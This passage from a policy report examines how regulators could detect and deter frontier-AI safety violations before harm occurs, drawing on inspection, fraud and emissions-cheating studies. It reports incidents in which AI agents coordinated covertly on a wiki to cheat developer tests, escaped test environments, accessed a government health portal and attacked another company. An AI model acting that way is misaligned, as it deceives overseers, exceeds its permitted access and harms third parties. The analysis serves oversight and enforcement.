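If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, when developers would be using models several generations newer. This delay is a serious weakness, and Hashim and colleagues call it the bill's biggest problem. The new regulator would need some time to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could start demanding documents long before it was ready to test models.

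It is also uncertain whether these bills will become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump could veto a bill.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

The US Constitution limits how officials can use a right to inspect. In September 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. His agency's selection process had picked the company, and he had received no complaint about it. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with the owner, because the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches covers businesses as well as homes.

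Under the ruling, an agency can still get a warrant for an inspection by showing that it chose the company under a neutral plan, such as one to visit every large AI developer twice a year. It doesn't have to show that the company has probably broken the law. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can be a surprise.

Inspectors can search a business without a warrant if it belongs to a "closely regulated" industry, where businesses have long accepted government oversight, and the search meets three conditions. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest, surprise visits must be necessary, and the law must limit when and what officials can search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to add hotels to this category, saying it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms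 dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

A state could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list of closely regulated industries, which can be inspected without a warrant, because a single failure could kill many people. In *Patel*, the Court noted that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. But the exception for these industries also depends on a history of regulation, and the first American law on frontier AI safety took effect only in January 2026. Legislators would be safer requiring warrants, which would delay an inspector only briefly.

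Under *Patel*, the government usually cannot punish a business for refusing a demand for records until the business has had a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge. An inspector who asked an AI developer for a week of monitoring logs might therefore have to wait. The Court suggested that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering could guard the records in the meantime. A law could require the developer to preserve its logs from the moment it receives the demand.

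### Trade secrets

A regulator can usually demand trade secrets but has to protect them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged federal rules on the use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. It held that the government could require the data as a condition of selling a pesticide, but might owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality and then disclosed the data or let competitors benefit from it. An AI law could similarly state in advance what inspectors may see, whom they may tell and what the public will learn.

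Developers have a better argument about theft. A copy of a frontier model on a poorly guarded government computer would attract foreign spies, and a leak might do more harm than the inspection was meant to prevent. Inspectors could avoid most of this risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers and taking away only their results. They would then need to check that the company had given them the right model and had not changed it during the test.

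### Do inspections work?

The best American evidence comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

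Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces than at uninspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or the companies' chances of survival. The regulator chose the workplaces at random, so the inspections probably caused the improvement. The inspectors found hazards worth fixing without needing an accident or a complaint, as pre-harm enforcement requires.

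In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) report an experiment with the same Gujarat regulator as in their study of pollution auditors. They roughly doubled inspections at a random half of 960 industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants cut their pollution only slightly.

Part of the explanation is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters. The random visits mostly found smaller violations, which a plant could safely ignore. The regulator was also good at choosing which plants to inspect. In its ordinary inspections, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times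 as much as the same number of random ones.

The two studies are compatible. A guardrail is cheap, so a factory owner may install one as soon as an inspector points out that it is missing, but pollution equipment is expensive to run, so an owner may wait to see whether a penalty follows. Many precautions in frontier AI are more like pollution control, because stopping a training run or delaying a release can cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

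An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer, because there are so few, but each carries out far more tests and training runs than officials could examine. Tips, incident reports and odd gaps in a developer's publications could help inspectors decide where to begin. Inspectors should also check some runs at random, because nobody can report a danger they haven't noticed. Anthropic, for example, found its model's false tip about a murder only by going through its own logs.

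### The inspectors who work at nuclear plants

A regulator can station inspectors inside a company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does at American nuclear plants. The NRC began placing these resident inspectors in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has normally kept at least two at each operating site. They work there full-time, and visiting specialists support them on particular inspections.

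Federal rules require the company to give the inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular plant employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. On an ordinary day, a resident inspector might visit the control room, watch a safety test, and read the problems that workers logged overnight. Plants must record and correct significant problems, so the inspectors regularly see evidence of small failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

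A resident AI inspector could do similar work. She might read the security alerts each morning, attend the meeting at which managers decide whether to release a model, and ask to see the test results behind the decision. An inspector at OpenAI could have read about the outage that agents caused on July 5, 2026. If she had also spoken to the team that found the agents' message board in May, she might have connected the two before the company did. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to log every safety problem, and without that requirement an inspector would depend much more on what staff chose to mention.

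Inspectors who spend years at one plant see the same managers every day, live in the same town and may come to share the company's view of which risks are acceptable. The NRC tries to prevent this by limiting how long an inspector stays at a site, usually to seven years, and by forbidding inspectors to own shares in the companies they regulate. Keeping two inspectors at each site also lets one question the other's judgment.

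The temptation to go easy on a developer could be stronger in AI. A developer can offer a government evaluator several times their salary, and an evaluator who hopes for such an offer may avoid antagonizing the company. A law could make evaluators wait a year or two before working for a company they had inspected, though this might also deter skilled people from becoming evaluators. Rotating evaluators between developers would be easier than rotating inspectors in the nuclear industry, because several leading developers have offices in San Francisco and evaluators wouldn't have to move house.

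An inspector can be on site and still not understand what is happening. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had worked at the plant throughout the years the hole was growing. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found or prevented the damage. NRC staff had known of some warning signs but had not recognized how serious they were.

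### Would officials understand what they received?

The same could easily happen at an AI company. Johnson writes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions telling the models how to behave. An official inspecting such monitoring has to judge whether one AI model would notice another misbehaving.

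The EU AI Office reported having more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. If a large developer gave officials all of its logs, they might not know which part to read.

A regulator that lacks expertise can partly make up for it by bringing in outside experts, as the AI Act allows. It can also start by checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, as a compliance auditor would. An experienced fraud investigator could find that out from emails and calendars.

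Governments compete for AI specialists with the companies they regulate. People who worked on the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues later took jobs with both. Michael Chen, one of the writers, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI.

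## How likely is a violation to surface before harm occurs?

Nobody has measured how often an AI developer's violations come to light before they cause harm. Researchers can count the violations that surfaced in time, but not the total number that took place. Even the first count is uncertain, because no court is known to have ruled that a developer broke California's SB 53, and the state has not yet published totals of the reports it receives.

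People who study corporate fraud have the same problem. Their best answer so far comes from the collapse of a large accounting firm, which exposed frauds that would normally have stayed hidden.

### How the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed hidden fraud

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal late that year, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also searched those companies for other scandals.

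Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this sudden scrutiny as a natural experiment. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. They assumed that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. The share of frauds that normally surface is then:

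*rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients*

For example, if frauds surfaced at 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former Andersen clients (invented figures), only a third of frauds would surface in normal times.

Dyck and colleagues also found about a third, with a best estimate of 33% and a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The result varied with how they defined fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action.

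Good evidence supports the first assumption. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to show signs of fraud. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the rate at which frauds surfaced did not differ significantly between the two groups. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since even suspicious auditors miss things, so the true detection rate is probably lower than a third. The study is also limited because auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds, and because "fraud" here means alleged fraud, since companies nearly always settle these cases before a verdict.

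### Why the rate for AI may be different

Public companies have to hire an auditor every year and follow detailed accounting rules. Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, and nobody has agreed on rules for testing whether a model is dangerous.

Fraud also creates victims who can sue. Dyck and colleagues found that the detection rate for securities fraud was 47% at large companies but 29% at smaller ones, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. When an AI developer skips a safety test and nothing has gone wrong yet, nobody has lost money that a lawyer could sue to recover.

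When a company commits fraud, at least one employee usually knows about it. But an AI developer may not know that its agents have escaped or that its monitoring doesn't work, so there may be nobody who can report the problem.

The one-third figure also includes frauds that surfaced after investors had lost money. The share that surfaced before any harm, which is what matters for pre-harm enforcement, must have been smaller.

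AI violations are easier to find in some respects because there are only a few frontier developers, watchdog groups read what they publish, and many of their employees care about safety. These advantages help most with violations in public documents. For conduct inside a company, an estimate of one third is more likely to be too high than too low, though this is only a judgment.

### Volkswagen's emissions cheating

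Volkswagen hid a violation for years even though many people inside the company knew about it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Volkswagen diesel scandal* traces the scheme to 2006, when stricter US limits forced the company to cancel production of many of its small diesel cars for the next model year. Volkswagen later sold diesels with a "defeat device", software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times more pollution than the standards allowed, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Company officials told the agency that all of Volkswagen's 3.0-liter diesel models in the United States had contained a defeat device since 2009.

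Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to California's air regulator on September 3, 2015, about six years after it began, not counting preparation. The number of insiders who knew is uncertain. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that about 40 employees had destroyed documents to hide the scheme, though some of them may have learned of it only near the end.

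ICCT, a nonprofit that researches clean transport, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. It wasn't looking for cheating. A West Virginia University team tested three cars for it on the road and in a laboratory between March and May 2013, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). Some Volkswagen models exceeded the legal emissions limits by 5 to 35 times. ICCT published the results in 2014 and informed California, the EPA and Volkswagen.

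Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall in December 2014 but did not admit to the defeat device until September 2015. Regulators were already refusing to approve the company's next diesel models when, in August 2015, an employee explained the software to California officials against supervisors' instructions. The outside tests therefore prompted the insider's disclosure.

The researchers could find the problem because they had access to the cars and could measure their exhaust. An outsider can similarly test an AI model that is on sale, but not one that a developer uses only internally. Regulators had also tested Volkswagen's cars, but the software could detect their tests. The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would start screening for defeat devices.

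### The known AI cases

A security breach at OpenAI stayed hidden from the public for more than a year. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board that spring, but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

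In the other case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2022 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases, but the board had not reviewed the test. The public found out in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

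*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June 2026, and that outside researchers found the edits only in late August. The agents were using the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

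The wiki case is also the first in this group that a developer is known to have reported under an AI law. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before Reuters published its story on September 4, the Commission learned of the hijacking before the public did.

In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into Australia's Medicare site and accessed non-public data, officials told Health Tech World (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose this, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and Australia's prime minister complained about the wait. The government may have lengthened the wait, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that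 show delays and worries in Canberra.

The table lists the main known cases. Not all of them involved breaking a law, but a regulator would have wanted to know about each one.

| Conduct | Who noticed first | Time until the public knew | Route to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Insiders | About a year and a half | Former employee, through the press |
| Theft of OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | OpenAI | More than a year | Press |
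| Safeguards and risk ratings allegedly missing from OpenAI's releases, 2026 | The Midas Project | Up to about three months | Public complaints |
| OpenAI agents' hijacking of a German wiki, May and June 2026 | Unclear; both OpenAI staff and outside researchers knew by late August | Up to four months | OpenAI's report to the EU, on an unknown date; press |
| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health site, June 2026 | Unclear | Nearly three months | OpenAI's disclosure |
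| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Five days; ten for OpenAI's role | Victim's report to law enforcement; public statements |
| Anthropic models' access to real systems during tests | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic's published review |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic | 83 days | Anthropic's published report |
| More than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests | Probably OpenAI in most cases | The public still lacks details of most | OpenAI's answers to California's Attorney General |

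As one would expect, the two cases that took longest to surface happened inside companies, where outsiders had little evidence. The attack on Hugging Face surfaced fastest, because a capable victim saw it happening. But the table includes only cases that surfaced, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a violation is to surface.

The table also understates how long recent incidents stay hidden. An incident from June 2026 that was public by early December cannot have stayed hidden for more than about six months. Another incident from the same month might surface in 2028, which would raise the average delay for 2026.

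The California Attorney General's Office published OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control in its complaint. This is the closest thing to a full count of cases at one company, though it leaves out any that OpenAI never noticed. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the public probably has details of fewer than 20 of the cases, or less than a quarter.

A little like Andersen's collapse, the Hugging Face attack made developers search their own records and outsiders look harder. Incidents from May, June and July came to light over the next three months. But a researcher could not use the attack to repeat the fraud calculation, because it put every leading AI developer under suspicion at once. Dyck and colleagues could compare Andersen's clients with companies that faced less suspicion.

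### What several weak routes add up to

Without a measured rate, it still helps to see how the routes combine. The figures below are invented. Suppose that a developer breaks a safety rule and that each route has the following chance of informing a regulator before any harm occurs:

- the developer's own report: 20%
- an employee: 15%
- an outside auditor: 20%
- a victim, journalist or watchdog: 10%

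If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 49%. The regulator would therefore learn of about 51% of violations, although no single route reveals more than 20%.

The 51% estimate assumes that the developer knows what it has done. Suppose that in half of all cases it doesn't. In those cases the developer has nothing to report, its employees have nothing to reveal, and an auditor who reads its records sees nothing wrong. The regulator learns of the violation only if an outsider notices it, which has a 10% chance of happening. Overall, the regulator learns of 51% of the violations the developer knows about and 10% of the others, or about 31% of all violations.

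With the same figures, if better legal protection doubled the chance of an employee report to 30%, the total chance that a violation surfaces before harm would rise from 31% to 35%. If auditors instead ran new tests and read neglected logs, giving them a 20% chance of finding violations the developer had missed, the total would rise to about 40%. With these numbers, searching for unnoticed violations would help more than encouraging people to report the ones they know about. The result would change if developers were usually aware of their violations.

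In practice, the routes are not independent and often fail together. An employee who is afraid to call a regulator may also be afraid to speak frankly to an auditor, and poor records make every kind of investigation harder. In the worst case, all the routes catch the same obvious violations, and the regulator learns of only 20% of the violations the developer knows about, instead of 51%. But one route can also help another, as when an employee tells an inspector which records to demand.

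### Why speed matters as much as eventual discovery

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a hidden violation has a 5% chance of surfacing each month. The chance that it surfaces within n months is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Time since the violation began | Chance that it has surfaced |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 7% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 1 year | 46% |
| 3 years | 84% |

A regulator in this position would eventually discover most violations, but if harm occurred after six months, it would have missed about three quarters of them by then. In the six weeks or so between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face, the chance of discovering a violation would have been only 7%.

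Officials also need time to act on what they learn. If they needed two months to get the records and issue an order, they could prevent harm at six months only if the violation surfaced in the first four, and the chance of preventing it would fall from 26% to 19%. They may need longer than two months. More than a year passed between ICCT's report on Volkswagen's emissions and the company's admission, and California still lacked details seven weeks after it subpoenaed OpenAI.

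The monthly chance of detection would have to rise from 5% to about 11% for half of violations to surface within six months. An inspector inside the company who checks security alerts every day might achieve that rate for some violations. An annual audit could find a skipped test with near certainty and still come too late, because a developer may train and release several models between audits.

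Assuming a steady 5% is also too simple. Violations that are easy to detect surface early, so one that has stayed hidden for two years is probably hard to detect and may have a much smaller chance of surfacing in the next month.

### Which violations are likely to surface?

Missing or contradictory public documents are the most likely to surface, usually within weeks or months, as the Midas Project's complaints show.

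Intrusions into other organizations' systems have a fair chance of surfacing if the victim is watchful or the developer searches its logs. They often surface only after they have done some harm, but they may be an early sign of a worse event.

False statements about tests are harder to catch, because someone has to compare them with internal records. METR could do this for Anthropic's August risk report only because Anthropic let it read a private version.

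Skipped tests and waived safeguards are unlikely to surface quickly unless someone inside reports them. The test in India became public after about a year and a half, through a former employee. Illinois's audits could make discovery much more likely from 2028, at least where the developer has promised a specific test.

A theft of a developer's secrets may never surface, because the thief wants to keep it quiet, the company may be embarrassed to disclose it, and SB 53 seldom requires a report. Dangers that the developer has overlooked and that leave no trace outside the company are the least likely to surface in time. They may also be the most serious, because nobody is working to fix them.

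### What data would allow an estimate?

Random audits would help most in estimating how often violations surface. Suppose auditors picked 200 promised safety tests at random from all the large developers and found that 12 had not taken place. If four of those 12 had already come to light another way, the estimated detection rate for skipped tests would be about a third. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 10% and 65%, so the auditors would need to repeat the audit for several years. They would also have to choose the tests themselves, because a developer would offer its best-documented ones.

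Compulsory logs would let auditors look for problems that the developer had missed. If the law required developers to record every time an agent left its permitted environment, including when it happened and when someone noticed, auditors could directly measure how long detection took. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying it has created a framework for identifying and disclosing more of its models' misbehavior. The framework could produce useful records, but if the company decides what to disclose, outsiders still won't know what share of the misbehavior they are seeing.

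Anonymous surveys could reveal violations that staff know about but have never reported. Dyck and colleagues note that economists have surveyed companies to study hidden accounting misconduct. A survey of AI developers' staff could ask whether they had seen their company break a safety commitment in the past year, and whether anyone outside the company had found out. Several people might describe the same violation, so the survey would have to ask for its type and rough date to identify duplicates, without identifying respondents.

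Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of the total, by a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose auditors find 20 violations, staff describe 15, and six appear on both lists. The auditors have found six of the staff's 15, or 40%. If they found the same share of all violations, there were 50 in total, of which the two lists together contain 29. But both groups would tend to notice the most obvious violations, which would make the estimate too low. Violations that nobody at the company had noticed would be missing from the staff's list, so auditors would have to estimate those separately, by running new tests and checking random samples of the logs.

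## How much does the chance of being caught deter a developer?

A company that expects to get away with a violation has little reason to avoid it, even if the penalty is large. The standard theory comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an economics essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money.

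For a company that cares only about money, the theory gives a simple rule. Let G be what the company gains from a violation, F the penalty, and p the chance that the company has to pay it. On average the company expects to pay p × F, so the law deters it if:

*p × F ≥ G*, which is the same as *F ≥ G ÷ p*

If the chance of paying a penalty falls by half, the penalty has to double to deter a developer as much. That chance is somewhat lower than the chance of being caught, because a regulator that detects a violation still has to prove it.

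### Why SB 53's fines cannot deter on their own

Suppose a large developer could gain $10 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early. That is about a week's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest size SB 53's penalties apply to. If the chance of having to pay a penalty is 30%, close to the rough estimate for corporate fraud, the penalty must be at least $10 million ÷ 0.3, or about $33 million, to deter the developer.

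SB 53's penalty section, *§ 22757.15* of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A developer that gained $10 million by skipping a test, with a 30% chance of being caught, would therefore expect to pay at most $300,000 for one violation. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would come out $9 million ahead. The state might argue that the developer committed several violations, for example by skipping the test and then lying about it. But canceling the gain would take ten maximum fines if detection were certain, and 34 at a 30% chance.

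Besides paying a fine, a company that is caught may lose customers and be sued by people its model has harmed. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, warns clients about lost public goodwill and whistleblower lawsuits as well as the $1 million penalty. In the example, losses other than the fine would have to total about $32 million to deter the developer.

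A court order can also deter by taking away the gain. If the state could make the developer withdraw the model before it had earned anything, the developer would keep its $10 million only if nobody caught it. The necessary penalty would then fall from $33 million to about $23 million. If the state were certain to catch the developer at once, it would not need a fine.

The people who decide to skip a test may not bear any of these losses. SB 53's civil penalties fall on the company, while a manager who meets a launch date may get a bonus and leave before anyone investigates. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) argues that the law deters corporate crime only if the employees who commit it expect to lose more than they gain. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at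 the company and at the managers themselves. Company shares may help, because employees who hold them for years lose money if a scandal lowers the share price. Personal disgrace could also matter in a field with few leading employers, but only if the public learns who made the decision.

### Why certainty and speed may matter more than severity

Under Becker's rule, a higher chance of being caught can substitute for a larger fine, and vice versa. A 30% chance of paying $33 million deters a purely calculating company about as much as a 60% chance of paying $17 million. Because investigators cost money and raising a fine costs the regulator almost nothing, the cheapest policy seems to be to catch few violators and fine them very heavily.

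Raising the fine to make up for weak detection fails when the offender can't pay it or the law doesn't allow one that large. California has the second problem. Its maximum fine is $1 million, so the state has to rely on catching more violations and on the other consequences of exposure.

People may also respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty, even when both change the expected penalty equally. Becker noted that experienced judges commonly believe this, though in his theory it is true only of people who like taking risks. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites evidence that a high chance of a small fine deters individuals more than a low chance of a large one. A company with lawyers and accountants may weigh the odds more carefully than an individual offender would, but individual managers still make its decisions.

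Speed matters partly because a distant penalty deters less. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, it will treat a $33 million fine three years from now like a $25 million fine today. A 30% chance of paying it is then equivalent to $7.5 million, which is less than the $10 million gain. A developer that expects to grow very quickly may discount the future much more heavily.

Early detection lets a regulator stop a dangerous test or withdraw a model before harm occurs. For pre-harm enforcement, this is a stronger reason to prefer speed than any in Becker's formula.

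However, the chance of being caught deters companies only if being caught has consequences. According to a draft of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when a federal pollution inspection ended in a fine, violations fell substantially across the state. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on other companies.

### Publicity as a penalty

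Some companies fear publicity more than fines. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. That April, under a similar regional rule, OSHA announced a $73,275 fine against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

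Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA usually publicized only the larger penalty. OSHA had not announced this rule, so companies could not have prepared for it. Johnson compared what happened afterward at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, issued a press release about one workplace's violations, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. The effect weakened with distance but continued for up to 31 miles. Serious injuries also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by up to 48%. The paper estimated that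 OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

Companies may have feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of flavorings a week after OSHA publicized violations there. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

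Companies improved a great deal where unions were strong, even if they had no union of their own, but did not improve at all where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers a reason to demand safer conditions, and strong unions give them the power to insist. This suggests that the press releases worked mainly by making exposure more damaging, and less by convincing managers that OSHA would catch them. The study is therefore better evidence that publicity works as a penalty than that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

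Publicity could deter AI developers if researchers, business customers or investors reacted to it. Skilled researchers are scarce and can threaten to leave, which gives them some of the power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. But many of them own shares in the company, so they may not want a scandal to become public. Ordinary users may not care that a developer skipped a test if they like its chatbot.

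The figure of 210 inspections would not apply to AI, because it depends on a press release reaching many similar workplaces. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) quotes Johnson as saying that OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles after a release. There are only a few frontier developers, although each accounts for a large share of the danger. One company's bad publicity may have changed another's behavior when Anthropic searched its own test records after the Hugging Face attack.

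### When does it pay a developer to report itself?

A regulator can learn of more violations without hiring more investigators if it fines companies less for violations they report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages. The regulator doesn't have to spend money detecting violations that companies report, and a company that reports pays a smaller fine for certain instead of risking a larger one.

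A company that cares only about money will report its own violation if the reduced penalty is no more than what it expects to pay by staying silent. With a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, it would report if the reduced penalty were $300,000 or less. If the regulator charges exactly $300,000, breaking the rule is no cheaper than before, because the company expects to pay the same amount whether or not it reports.

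A bigger discount for self-reporting brings in more reports but can make violations profitable. Suppose the law imposed a penalty of $34 million, just enough to stop the developer from skipping its test to gain $10 million. If self-reporting cut the penalty to $5 million, the developer could skip the test, report itself and keep $5 million of the gain. Admati and colleagues warn that discounts for self-reporting can increase total harm in this way.

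SB 53 offers no fixed reduction in fines for reporting a critical safety incident. But an incident is not necessarily a violation, so the developer may owe no fine for it. A developer that reports may have more to fear from investigators asking about broken promises or from customers finding out about the incident.

Whether it makes sense for a developer to report an incident can therefore depend on confidentiality. In an invented example, an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business if it became public. If the developer stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the state will discover the incident, publicize it and impose a $1 million fine. If the developer reports it in confidence, there is a 5% chance of a leak.

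| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30% of $21 million, or $6.3 million |
| Reports, and the state publishes the report | $20 million |
| Reports in confidence | 5% of $20 million, or $1 million |

If the state published every report, a purely calculating developer would stay silent even though reporting carried no fine. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which therefore gives developers a reason to be honest. But the exemption also means one company's incident puts less pressure on the others. A regulator could try to get both benefits by keeping reported incidents confidential and publicizing the ones developers hid. It would still have to make sure that people and organizations found out if a model had entered their systems.

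### Why a developer might stop looking

A developer can report only what it knows, and the law may give it a reason not to find out. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) raises this problem for companies that are liable for any misconduct by their employees. Monitoring discourages some misconduct, which saves the company money. But it also creates evidence of the misconduct that still happens, and the government can demand that evidence or learn of it from employees.

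In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees of a company without monitoring break the law, and each has a one in five chance of being caught, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but each has a one in two chance of being caught, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offenses but leaves the company worse off, even before it pays for the monitoring, and a larger fine would give it more reason not to monitor.

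The same logic applies if AI agents replace employees. A developer that records everything its agents do can stop some of them from escaping a test environment, but its logs also show how many escaped. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control against it, a number that a developer would not have had if it had never counted.

Developers also have good reasons to monitor. An escaped agent can shut down the company's systems or reveal its secrets, and a model that cheats on tests is less useful to customers. A developer is therefore unlikely to stop monitoring altogether, but it might look less carefully for failures it would have to report than for those that hurt its business. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has cut its monitoring to avoid reporting failures, though outsiders would struggle to detect this.

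Local agencies in the United States run many of the air pollution monitors that show whether their own area meets federal limits. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors stopped recording on days when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

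The usual remedy is a separate penalty for failing to monitor or report. Suppose each fine in Arlen and Kraakman's example is $10 million and monitoring costs $2 million. The company expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't monitor and $17 million if it does, so it will monitor only if not monitoring costs it at least $7 million more. Arlen and Kraakman favor high penalties for misconduct, with large reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Those companies would still pay something for any misconduct that remained, so they would have a reason to prevent it.

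A failure to monitor may also be easier to prove than the incidents it conceals. An auditor who finds that a developer kept no logs for a month of agent tests can prove that failure without knowing what the agents did.

Reductions in penalties have to be large enough to make up for the greater chance of punishment a company faces when it polices itself. In 1991 the federal government adopted sentencing guidelines that lower a company's criminal fine if it has a good compliance program, reports its crimes or cooperates with investigators. Arlen found that these reductions were too small. They were smallest for large companies whose managers were involved, where the government most needs help. Crimes at publicly traded companies lasted about as long after the guidelines as before. From 1999 the Justice Department offered a stronger incentive by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies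 that policed themselves well.

SB 53 includes only part of this remedy. It penalizes a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, but no more heavily than for other violations, and it imposes no general duty to monitor. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed would add only part of what is missing.

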